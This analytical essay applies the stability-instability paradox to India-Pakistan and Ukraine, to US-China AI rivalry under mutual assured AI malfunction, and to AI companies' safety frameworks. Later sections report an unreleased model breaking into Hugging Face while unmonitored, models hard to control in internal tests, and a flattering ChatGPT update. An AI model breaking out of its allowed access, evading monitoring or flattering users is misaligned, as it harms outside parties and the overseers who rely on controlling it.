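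Both readings can be true, since nuclear danger could have kept India's tanks out of Pakistan while making a missile strike look like a safe alternative. But the next conflict should stop at about the same level if the cap is a fixed limit, and go further if each success makes leaders bolder. Modi's speech of 12 May suggests that it would go further. He said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them, which implies that Pakistani military targets could be hit from the first day. One of McClafferty's interviewees expects the next confrontation to begin where this one ended.

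Pakistani experts object to the idea of a safe space for conventional war, because Pakistan's policy is meant to eliminate it. Pakistan's foreign ministry said the country's counterstrikes had reinforced the credibility of its deterrence, and it rejected India's claim to have established a "new normal". India's government believes it has shown there is room for conventional attacks. At least one side is wrong about the threshold. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, treats these rival accounts as important for what could come next.

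McClafferty places the India-Pakistan conflict in Bell and Macdonald's stability-instability category, in which neither side has much reason to use nuclear weapons first. But Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how little reason Pakistan had to do so. If a government thinks it is in the safest kind of crisis while its rival thinks the crisis is more dangerous, that government will probably strike too deep.

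### The moving limits in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an attack by a nuclear power on a country without nuclear weapons, so the paradox applies mainly to Russia and the NATO states that armed Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert three days after the invasion began. In September 2022, he threatened to use "all the means at our disposal" to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing.

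NATO governments sent Ukraine weapons in stages, beginning with shoulder-fired missiles. They added longer-range rocket artillery in mid-2022 and promised tanks in January 2023. British cruise missiles arrived that spring and F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024, the United States let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles into Russia. That same week, Russia published a nuclear doctrine that broadened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. It also hit Dnipro with a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, though this one carried none.

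Ukraine itself crossed other apparent limits. In November 2022 it retook the city of Kherson, which Russia had declared its own territory six weeks earlier. Its army entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 its drones destroyed bombers belonging to Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to any of these actions.

The limits on weapons and targets therefore moved a long way, but the limit on who could fight stayed in place. NATO never openly sent its own forces into battle or enforced a no-fly zone. Sood observes that the United States and its main partners ruled out direct involvement from the beginning, for several reasons. Ukraine, with its existence at stake, fought on despite the threats.

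This record doesn't prove that the threats were empty. Western governments often took months to approve a weapon, partly because they feared escalation, and Russia used the time to prepare. Sending weapons gradually may also have made each step safe, since no single delivery was worth a nuclear war. If NATO had sent everything in March 2022, Russia might have reacted in the same way or much more violently, and nobody can tell which from the outcome of the gradual policy.

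*Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* (Park, 2026) uses Ukraine as its main example of an "extended" paradox. Russia's arsenal keeps NATO's forces out, so Russia can fight without fearing a counter-invasion. The NATO powers can arm Ukraine but can't risk ending the war by force. In Park's view, this creates a nuclear ceiling between the patrons, and a conventional war can go on beneath it for years.

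The first half of this argument is persuasive. It matches the superpowers' restraint in Korea and Vietnam, and it explains how NATO's restraint and Russia's persistence could have the same cause. But Park says leaders perceive the ceiling as unbreakable, and also says NATO held back because it feared a direct clash would lead to nuclear war. If NATO had thought the ceiling unbreakable, it could have sent troops, so its restraint fits the high-risk version better.

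The nuclear ceiling on escalation also can't explain why a war is long. Park applies the idea to three conflicts in 2025, but India and Pakistan fought for only four days and Israel and Iran for twelve. Countries also fought long wars before nuclear weapons existed, as China and Japan did from 1937 to 1945. A simpler explanation for the length of the war in Ukraine is that the two armies were too evenly matched for a quick victory and outsiders kept supplying both. Nuclear weapons may have removed one way of ending the war, but that is a more modest claim than Park's.

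The Israel-Iran case is even weaker. Park argues that Russia stayed out because of the nuclear balance with the United States. But Russia had no treaty obligation to defend Iran and its army was tied down in Ukraine, so it would probably have stayed out anyway. The newest work Park cites dates from March 2022, so the article has no direct evidence of what any of these leaders were thinking in 2025.

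### How small risks add up

Even a small risk of nuclear war in each crisis adds up over many crises, so the five that India and Pakistan have survived since Kargil don't show that such crises are safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each crisis has a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of surviving ten would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of nuclear war.

Five safe outcomes tell us very little about whether the risk is 2%, zero or something much worse:

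| Chance of nuclear war in each crisis | Chance of surviving five | Chance of catastrophe within ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2% | 90% | 18% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% |
| 20% | 33% | 89% |

If each crisis carried a 20% risk of nuclear use, two rivals would still get through five crises without it about a third of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, five crises without nuclear use rule out only risks above about 45% per crisis.

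The calculation also assumes that every crisis is equally dangerous. Experience may lower the risk, since both militaries have practised telling each other what they have hit and when they have finished, but it may also raise the risk if leaders conclude that they can safely strike deeper. Four crises with a 1% risk each add up to about 4%. If the risk starts at 1% and doubles each time, the total is about 14%, and most of that comes from the last two crises. Both countries survived the raids of 2016, but that is weak evidence about the danger of hitting airbases near the capital.

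A 2% risk of nuclear war would also outweigh the losses governments normally count when they call a conflict limited. If a nuclear war killed 20 million people, a 2% chance of one would mean 400,000 expected deaths, 2,000 times as many as in a crisis that killed 200.

Near misses are better evidence about the risk of escalation than the fact that past crises ended without nuclear war, because they show how control can fail. In March 2022, in peacetime, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. In May 2025, India was deliberately firing the same type of missile at Pakistan, so Pakistan would have found it much harder to recognise a similar launch as an accident.

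## Could states that fear an AI catastrophe compete more recklessly short of one?

The paradox could in principle apply to shared fears other than that of nuclear war. Some governments and AI developers worry that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might escape human control or let its owner dominate every other country. If the United States and China both feared those outcomes, each might trust the other to stop short of them and then take more risks with everything else.

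The nuclear cases suggest four conditions that the paradox needs in any field:

1. All sides want to avoid the same catastrophe.
2. Each side is confident that this fear will hold the others back.
3. They can recognise a boundary beyond which the catastrophe becomes likely.
4. They can gain something worthwhile beneath that boundary.

As in the nuclear cases, a challenger may be confident that a small fight will stay small or that its frightened rival will give way. A state without either kind of confidence may still be reckless, but the paradox doesn't explain why.

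There is little research on this question. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at a wide variety of tasks, has received more rigorous attention as a technology than for its effect on US-Chinese competition.

### Would the fear restrain anyone?

An AI that escaped human control could harm its makers as much as anyone else, so the American and Chinese governments both have a reason to avoid it. But if the United States alone controlled a superintelligence, that might be a catastrophe for China and a triumph for the United States. Neither country could expect a comparable gain from nuclear war.

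An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that it is rational for states to ignore the risk of extinction and race, because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gains supremacy. If that is right, the paradox doesn't apply, because states would be reckless about the catastrophe itself.

But a state that causes a shared loss also suffers it. A RAND report models the decision as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and dangers such as uncontrolled AI and great-power war. A simpler example with invented numbers shows when fear would be enough to prevent a race. A state that wins sole control of superintelligence gains 50 and its rival loses 50, but if either state loses control of it, both lose 1,000. The chance of losing control is 5% if one state races alone and 8% if both race, in which case each is equally likely to win.

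| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −97.5 |
| **Race** | −2.5 | −80 |

A state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to race, most of the danger will exist anyway, and it would rather not lose the contest as well. The fear and the prize are the same whether the rival races or holds back, so a state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. If the prize were worth more than about 53, a state would race even against a rival that held back, and the Lowy Institute's argument would hold.

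Washington and Beijing have little basis for such confidence, because neither can reliably check what the other's AI laboratories are doing. One well-known proposal would use threats to make up for this lack of trust.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. Since every state expects this, none should find the bid worth making.

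Unlike nuclear retaliation, the sabotage would come before any attack, while the dangerous project is still under way. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes as its main boundary an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. Below that boundary, it recommends that states compete hard by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. It also distinguishes destabilising projects from acceptable uses, such as a data centre that runs consumer services.

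If MAIM worked, it would therefore create all four conditions by design. States would dread a bid for superintelligence, trust the threat of sabotage to prevent one, know roughly where the boundary was, and have plenty to compete for without crossing it. Snyder and Jervis worried about this kind of arrangement, but the debate over MAIM has largely ignored them. Hendrycks and Khoja don't mention the stability-instability paradox, *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't seem to apply it, and none of the critics discussed below names it. The claims below about the paradox and MAIM are therefore inferences from the nuclear theory.

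Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe responses. Here it is with some examples and the trouble that the paradox would predict at each step:

| Step | Example | Possible trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing details of a project | Seems safe, and may also help the spy's own country catch up |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling the training of a new model | Seems safe, because the victim may not notice or may be unable to prove who did it |
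| Overt cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's power or cooling | The victim knows about the attack but may fear where retaliation would lead |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre | The attacker relies on the victim's fear of nuclear war |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | The two states may already be close to all-out war |

The low-risk version of the paradox would cause the most trouble on the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Sabotaging a training run need not kill anyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect little diplomatic fallout from covert attacks. A government that felt sure the contest would never escalate to missile strikes might routinely sabotage its rival's projects, including those nowhere near superintelligence.

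Some of this competition would happen anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when the stakes are low. Ordinary espionage between the United States and China therefore isn't evidence for the paradox. Evidence for it would be an increase in sabotage that occurred because both governments had become more confident that it would stay limited.

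A more severe attack depends on the victim's fear of escalation. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* comes closest to making the stability-instability argument. It suggests that, because both sides want to avoid nuclear conflict, Chinese leaders might think a limited attack, conventional or even with a small nuclear weapon, could disrupt an American superintelligence project without provoking full nuclear retaliation. But the catastrophe both sides fear in this scenario is nuclear war, not uncontrolled AI, so this is the original nuclear paradox applied to an attack on data centres.

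Fear of nuclear war would have this effect only if nuclear weapons still worked as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable, because nobody could test one in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys or other delivery methods. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, notes that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack to prevent that loss.

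### Fear can protect the builder too

The sabotaging state is usually defending the existing balance of power against a challenger that is trying to build superintelligence. Fear of escalation can embolden the challenger too.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a threat of sabotage may not be credible because the victim can threaten to escalate. In 2018, American policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to a risk of nuclear war, and in that case an American developer could carry on building its AI.

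The builder can also advance in small steps, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem". These steps are hard to stop, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival became dominant and 1,000 in a nuclear war. Sabotage works half the time and has a 0.1% chance of leading to nuclear war, so its expected loss is 1. If the rival attempts a leap that adds 10 percentage points to its chance of dominance, sabotage has an expected benefit of 5 and is worth the risk. If the rival takes a step that adds only 1 point, the expected benefit is 0.5, and the state does better by doing nothing. The rival can then take ten such steps and gain as much as it would have from the leap.

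A state could try to avoid this by treating a rival's first step as the beginning of the leap. But it would have to know where the rival was heading and persuade the rival that it was willing to risk a war over something minor. NATO had the same difficulty making nuclear threats over West Berlin believable.

Fear of escalation could encourage whichever side can leave the next dangerous decision to the other. If the builder moves forward a little, its rival must decide whether to attack, and if the rival quietly spoils a training run, the builder must decide whether to retaliate. Each has a reason to make small moves that leave the other with what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid disaster. MAIM could therefore prevent an open bid for superintelligence and still produce years of small advances and attacks.

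### Can anyone see the boundary?

Both sides also need to agree roughly on what counts as a small move. A nuclear missile launch is usually unmistakable, but AI research can become more autonomous gradually. If AI systems did 60% of a laboratory's research this year and 70% next year, nobody could say exactly when the research became an intelligence recursion.

Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a broader version of this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to come from a thousand incremental steps and to arrive much earlier in some fields than in others, which would leave no obvious moment for an attack. If he is right, states might also have less reason to attack, since no single advance would give a state complete dominance.

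In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres may be poor guides to progress for foreign spies, because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Research spread over many laboratories is also harder to follow than one large project.

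If states can't see each other's projects clearly, they could attack harmless projects more often than dangerous ones. Suppose a state attempts a recursion in 10 of 200 years, and its rival's spies notice 8 of those attempts. They also raise a false alarm in a tenth of the other 190 years. Only 8 of the 27 alarms, or about 30%, are then genuine. If the rival waits until a second, independent source agrees, about 77% of the alarms it acts on will be genuine. But it will miss 36% of real attempts instead of 20%, and it will lose time.

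Arnold describes how the shortage of time could lead to an early attack. A government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough can wait for better evidence or strike. If it also thinks the rival expects an attack and may strike first, waiting looks even worse. Vulnerable bombers created the same pressure to strike early in the 1950s. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

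This pressure to strike early counts against the low-risk version of the paradox, which depends on a stable top level. Two governments preparing to attack each other's laboratories at short notice wouldn't have that stability. They could still fight constantly at lower levels, but they would do so out of fear, with little confidence that the fighting would stay limited.

### The replies to the critics

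Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, because states that can't see each other's progress will be tempted to attack early whatever strategists recommend. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world, but a weaker one to Mazarr, who proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep pace with each other's progress and make their own systems harder to damage.

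They say an intelligence recursion is a specific enough red line to be useful, and that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They also think some vagueness can help. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

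The power grid is a good example of deterrence against the most severe attacks, but it doesn't show whether smaller attacks are deterred. A rival that avoided causing a national blackout might still break into utilities' computers and steal from American companies.

Another of Hendrycks and Khoja's replies unintentionally strengthens the case for the paradox. Wildeford and Delaney objected that the victim of an AI attack might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the chance of sabotage can deter a state from a dangerous project whoever the saboteur might be. Even if that's true, sabotage becomes more tempting when nobody can identify the saboteur and so nobody can punish it. Mueller similarly warns that covert attacks on AI projects would undermine deterrence that relies on punishment.

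Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if talks fail to establish the limits, an early, limited attack can show the rival that it has crossed a line. India and Pakistan had trouble interpreting such signals in May 2025. Hacking a data centre would be an even less reliable signal than bombing an airfield, since engineers might blame a fault or a criminal gang.

*Superintelligence Strategy* and its supporters call for more inspection and verification, which should reduce these mistakes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, and argues that states could make this arrangement more stable by getting better at monitoring and sabotaging rival projects. Better monitoring would help. But a state that builds up its ability to sabotage dangerous projects can use the same hackers and insiders against ordinary ones, so efforts to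 prevent the most serious conflicts could lead to more low-level sabotage.

Stronger security could instead reduce small attacks but leave a government that felt it had to stop a project with only the most dangerous way to do it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on threats to use missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. This explains why Hendrycks and Khoja warn against some kinds of hardening while Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and protecting AI facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay vulnerable so that states can stop each other, whereas Mazarr wants them secure so that nobody is tempted to try, which is also the argument for second-strike forces.

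### Do governments act as if they share the fear?

This matters little for now unless governments fear an AI catastrophe. Their 2026 statements suggest that some do, but the United States mostly treats falling behind as the greater danger.

The clearest official expression of the fear comes from Britain. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quoted Prime Minister Andy Burnham as saying that AI able to build itself without human control was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". Burnham proposed that humans must always retain control over AI systems, a boundary close to the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on Burnham's boundary. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global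 action* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

But Britain isn't one of the two main competitors, China and the United States, so its fear does little to restrain them. What those two say to each other matters more. At talks with President Trump in late September, President Xi Jinping proposed continuing their dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). CBS News reported the resulting agreement in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is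 the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the name doesn't show that the two governments share a fear of superintelligence in the narrower sense.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and Basu summarises its terms as pressing ahead and policing yourselves. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It shows that Washington sees a safety problem, but it is an arrangement with American companies and gives China no reason to believe that the United States would stop at any particular boundary.

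American statements about international rules suggest the same. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) included "the rejection of global governance" in the American position. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on 19 November that Trump still opposed global regulation. Within a day, though, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump as saying that the two leaders wanted to cooperate on safety rules. Both reports could be true if Trump wants a bargain with China but no international regulator. The two governments could then agree on a boundary with nobody checking that they kept to it.

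States have obvious military and economic incentives to compete below such a boundary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that in May the Department of War agreed with eight leading AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, and it refers to "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". On 2 September, G20 members described the economic benefits in *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which promises gains in productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress.

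States would want better weapons and faster growth even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence, so the paradox isn't needed to explain this kind of military and economic competition. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry by itself pushes countries and companies to cut corners on safety. Mazarr, writing earlier in 2026, found that neither Washington nor Beijing yet behaved as if a decisive moment was near, and that Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

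The paradox therefore probably isn't making the United States and China more reckless in AI now. The two governments have gains to compete for and share some fear of catastrophe, but they haven't agreed on a boundary and have little reason to trust each other's restraint. Any current recklessness is easier to explain by rivalry and the hope of winning.

A successful agreement could change that. Suppose both governments promised to keep humans in control of AI research, and each could verify that the other was doing so. The worst danger would fall, and each might then feel freer to sabotage the other's ordinary AI projects or to rush AI into weapons that a human only nominally supervises. If they also adopted Mazarr's promise not to attack each other's AI projects, that would address the sabotage, but it would also remove the threat of sabotage that enforces the boundary under MAIM. They would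 then have to rely on inspections.

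## Could AI companies' fear of catastrophe excuse recklessness in areas they see as safe?

Like governments, the managers of AI companies have a selfish reason to keep AI under human control. If they rely too much on fear of losing control to prevent the worst outcomes, at their own company and at its rivals, they may compete harder and check less wherever they think catastrophe is impossible. For example, they might do little testing before selling a homework helper or a chatbot for lonely people.

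The nuclear argument doesn't apply directly to AI companies. Secure arsenals can free a challenger to take smaller risks only if nuclear danger was holding it back before, and it's hard to imagine a company delaying a chatbot for fear that a competitor would respond with an uncontrollable AI. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation discourage careless products, and a company still faces all of these after it has taken precautions against catastrophe. The worry therefore depends on how people inside the company behave. Managers who have taken those precautions may feel they have dealt with safety as a whole, or they may spend so much on preventing catastrophe that little is left for other risks.

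### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that applies its strictest requirements at defined levels of danger. These levels are the closest thing the industry has to a threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. But OpenAI was still using the framework's levels in September, when its *Path to Astra* rated a new model "Critical" for its hacking ability.

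| Company | What triggers the strictest duties | What applies below that level | If a rival moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that could help cause a global catastrophe through weapons, sabotage or automated research | A Usage Policy, and research on AI's effects on society | The duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | AI with a "High" or "Critical" capability for severe harm | Other company safety rules | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
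| Google DeepMind | AI that reaches a "critical capability level" | Lighter assessment at lower "tracked" levels, and Google's AI Principles | Google says its security measures need wide adoption to give their full benefit |

A lot of harm falls below these thresholds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

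OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked whether a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. In the 2025 version, OpenAI decided that persuasion no longer qualified for tracking and left it to other company policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that society has to provide part of the answer to persuasive AI but thinks OpenAI is still responsible for addressing it.

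Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also high. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic leaves lesser harms mainly to its Usage Policy, which tells customers what they may not do with its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarified the requirements for high-risk uses in health and finance and added controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own. Anthropic made these rules more detailed in the same year that it rewrote its rules on catastrophic risks, so it was not neglecting lesser harms. But the Usage Policy sets rules for customers, not tests that Anthropic must pass before it launches a product.

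Google DeepMind has done the most to soften the boundary between critical risks and lesser ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April changes, explains that the new tracked levels trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. The levels still cover only certain kinds of severe risk, so they would probably not apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

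The companies have also left themselves room to respond to rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional commitment, arguing that if careful companies stop while others go on, the least careful ones will set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model when it is clearly in the lead, or when every competitor at that level has strong protections and Anthropic does not. It remains free to pause for other reasons. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve.

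*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that a comparable clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google is less explicit. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports Google's statement about wide adoption. That statement gives Google a reason to relax its safeguards if others don't follow, but Google doesn't say that it would.

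All of this flexibility concerns duties above the threshold, so it undermines the stability at the top level that the low-risk version of the paradox needs. A developer that reads its competitors' frameworks learns that their restraint may end if someone else pulls ahead. It therefore has reason to worry about the race for the most powerful systems, and little reason to think that race is under control while it competes over ordinary products.

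### Seat belts and aspirin bottles

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risks when something protects them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied American rules requiring seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman found that changes in driving had offset almost all of this benefit, and some of the data suggested that the devices saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

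Later research on seat belts has given the theory less support. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on how many people in each American state wore belts. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

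Medicine bottles offer a closer parallel to the AI companies. In the early 1970s, American regulators began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that the caps made parents less careful with all medicines, including those without such caps, and estimated that this led to about 3,500 extra child poisonings a year. However, in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), Gregory Rodgers estimated that the caps had cut children's death rate from those drugs by up to 45%. Both findings could be right, because a cap can keep a child out of one bottle while making parents less careful with others.

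The seat belt studies provide little evidence about AI companies. A seat belt protects the driver in the same crash that careless driving causes. If it halves the chance of dying in a crash, a driver can crash 50% more often and still be safer than before. But a safeguard against biological weapons doesn't reduce what an AI company would pay if its chatbot harmed a child, so it gives the company no new incentive to be careless with the chatbot.

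The parents in Viscusi's study had no such incentive either, since the caps did not protect their children from uncapped bottles. If the estimate is right, they became less careful anyway. People who run a company could make the same mistake. But a large company usually has lawyers, insurers and separate teams for separate risks, and some of them are responsible for noticing risks that others have stopped worrying about. Research on households can't show how often they succeed.

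### Held-back models and chatbot lawsuits

Late in 2026, the leading companies seemed cautious about their most powerful models but faced accusations of carelessness with products already on sale. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

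A month earlier, on 14 October, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

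Even if the states prove everything they allege, the two stories together don't demonstrate the paradox. The suits concern products that were already public, so a decision in late 2026 to hold back a newer model can't have caused the harm. OpenAI's older safety framework could have contributed, because it has been in place since 2023. To show that it did, we would need evidence that someone at OpenAI checked ChatGPT less carefully because the framework existed, and neither the allegations as reported nor the replies provide it.

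In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and more likely to validate users' doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. It had no launch test for flattery. Afterwards, it promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

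This was a weak check on a product that nobody thought could cause a catastrophe, which fits the worry. But a company simply trying to win customers would also look at users' approval. And OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework only ten days before the release, too late to explain why it had never built the test.

The most direct evidence comes from an unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing in July 2026. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's August report. OpenAI did check less because it expected little danger, but it isn't clear that trust in anyone's fear of catastrophe played a part, since monitoring costs money and a company has to decide where to spend it. OpenAI estimates that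 its new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

The Hugging Face break-in also suggests that companies may wrongly see their own offices as safe. Mills reports a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use only. A company that did this might think it had dealt with the danger, then give a model wide access to its code and research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In its policy, Anthropic also expects the risk of AI sabotage to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how they train its successors. At least one company has therefore noticed the problem, though these statements don't show how carefully it supervises its internal models.

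### What commercial pressure would predict

An AI company that had never thought about catastrophe would still have reasons to rush its chatbot. It wants customers before its rivals get them, and some of the harm from a hasty launch falls on people who can't easily sue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom on safety. The commercial explanation requires no assumption about what managers believe their fear will prevent, so we should start with it.

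The two explanations make different predictions. Commercial pressure should weaken checks both above and below the catastrophic threshold, most of all where competition is strongest. If companies are compensating for new protections, they should keep strict checks above the threshold and loosen those below it, and the loosening should come after they adopt the protections.

One way to test for compensation is to compare a company that adopts strict safeguards against catastrophe with a similar rival that doesn't. Suppose both spend ten days testing each ordinary update in January, when the first company adopts its safeguards, and by December it spends six days and the rival seven. Competition alone could explain three of the four days the first company cut, leaving at most one for the safeguards to explain. Even that day might have been lost because the safeguards took staff away from ordinary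 testing. If the company hired more testers and the day came back, the cause was a shortage of people, but if it didn't, complacency would be a better guess.

The companies' histories don't offer a good test of this. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That left little time to compare companies that had a framework with those that didn't, and competition over chatbots was intensifying throughout. Companies also rarely publish how long they spend testing an ordinary update. The state lawsuits might help by making internal messages public. A message saying that a consumer feature needed less review because the model had passed its tests for catastrophic risks would be far better evidence of risk compensation than any number of harmful chatbot conversations.

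The available evidence on how strictly companies guard against catastrophe is mixed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report were true, it would favour the commercial explanation over compensation, because compensation requires the company to keep its strongest protections in place.

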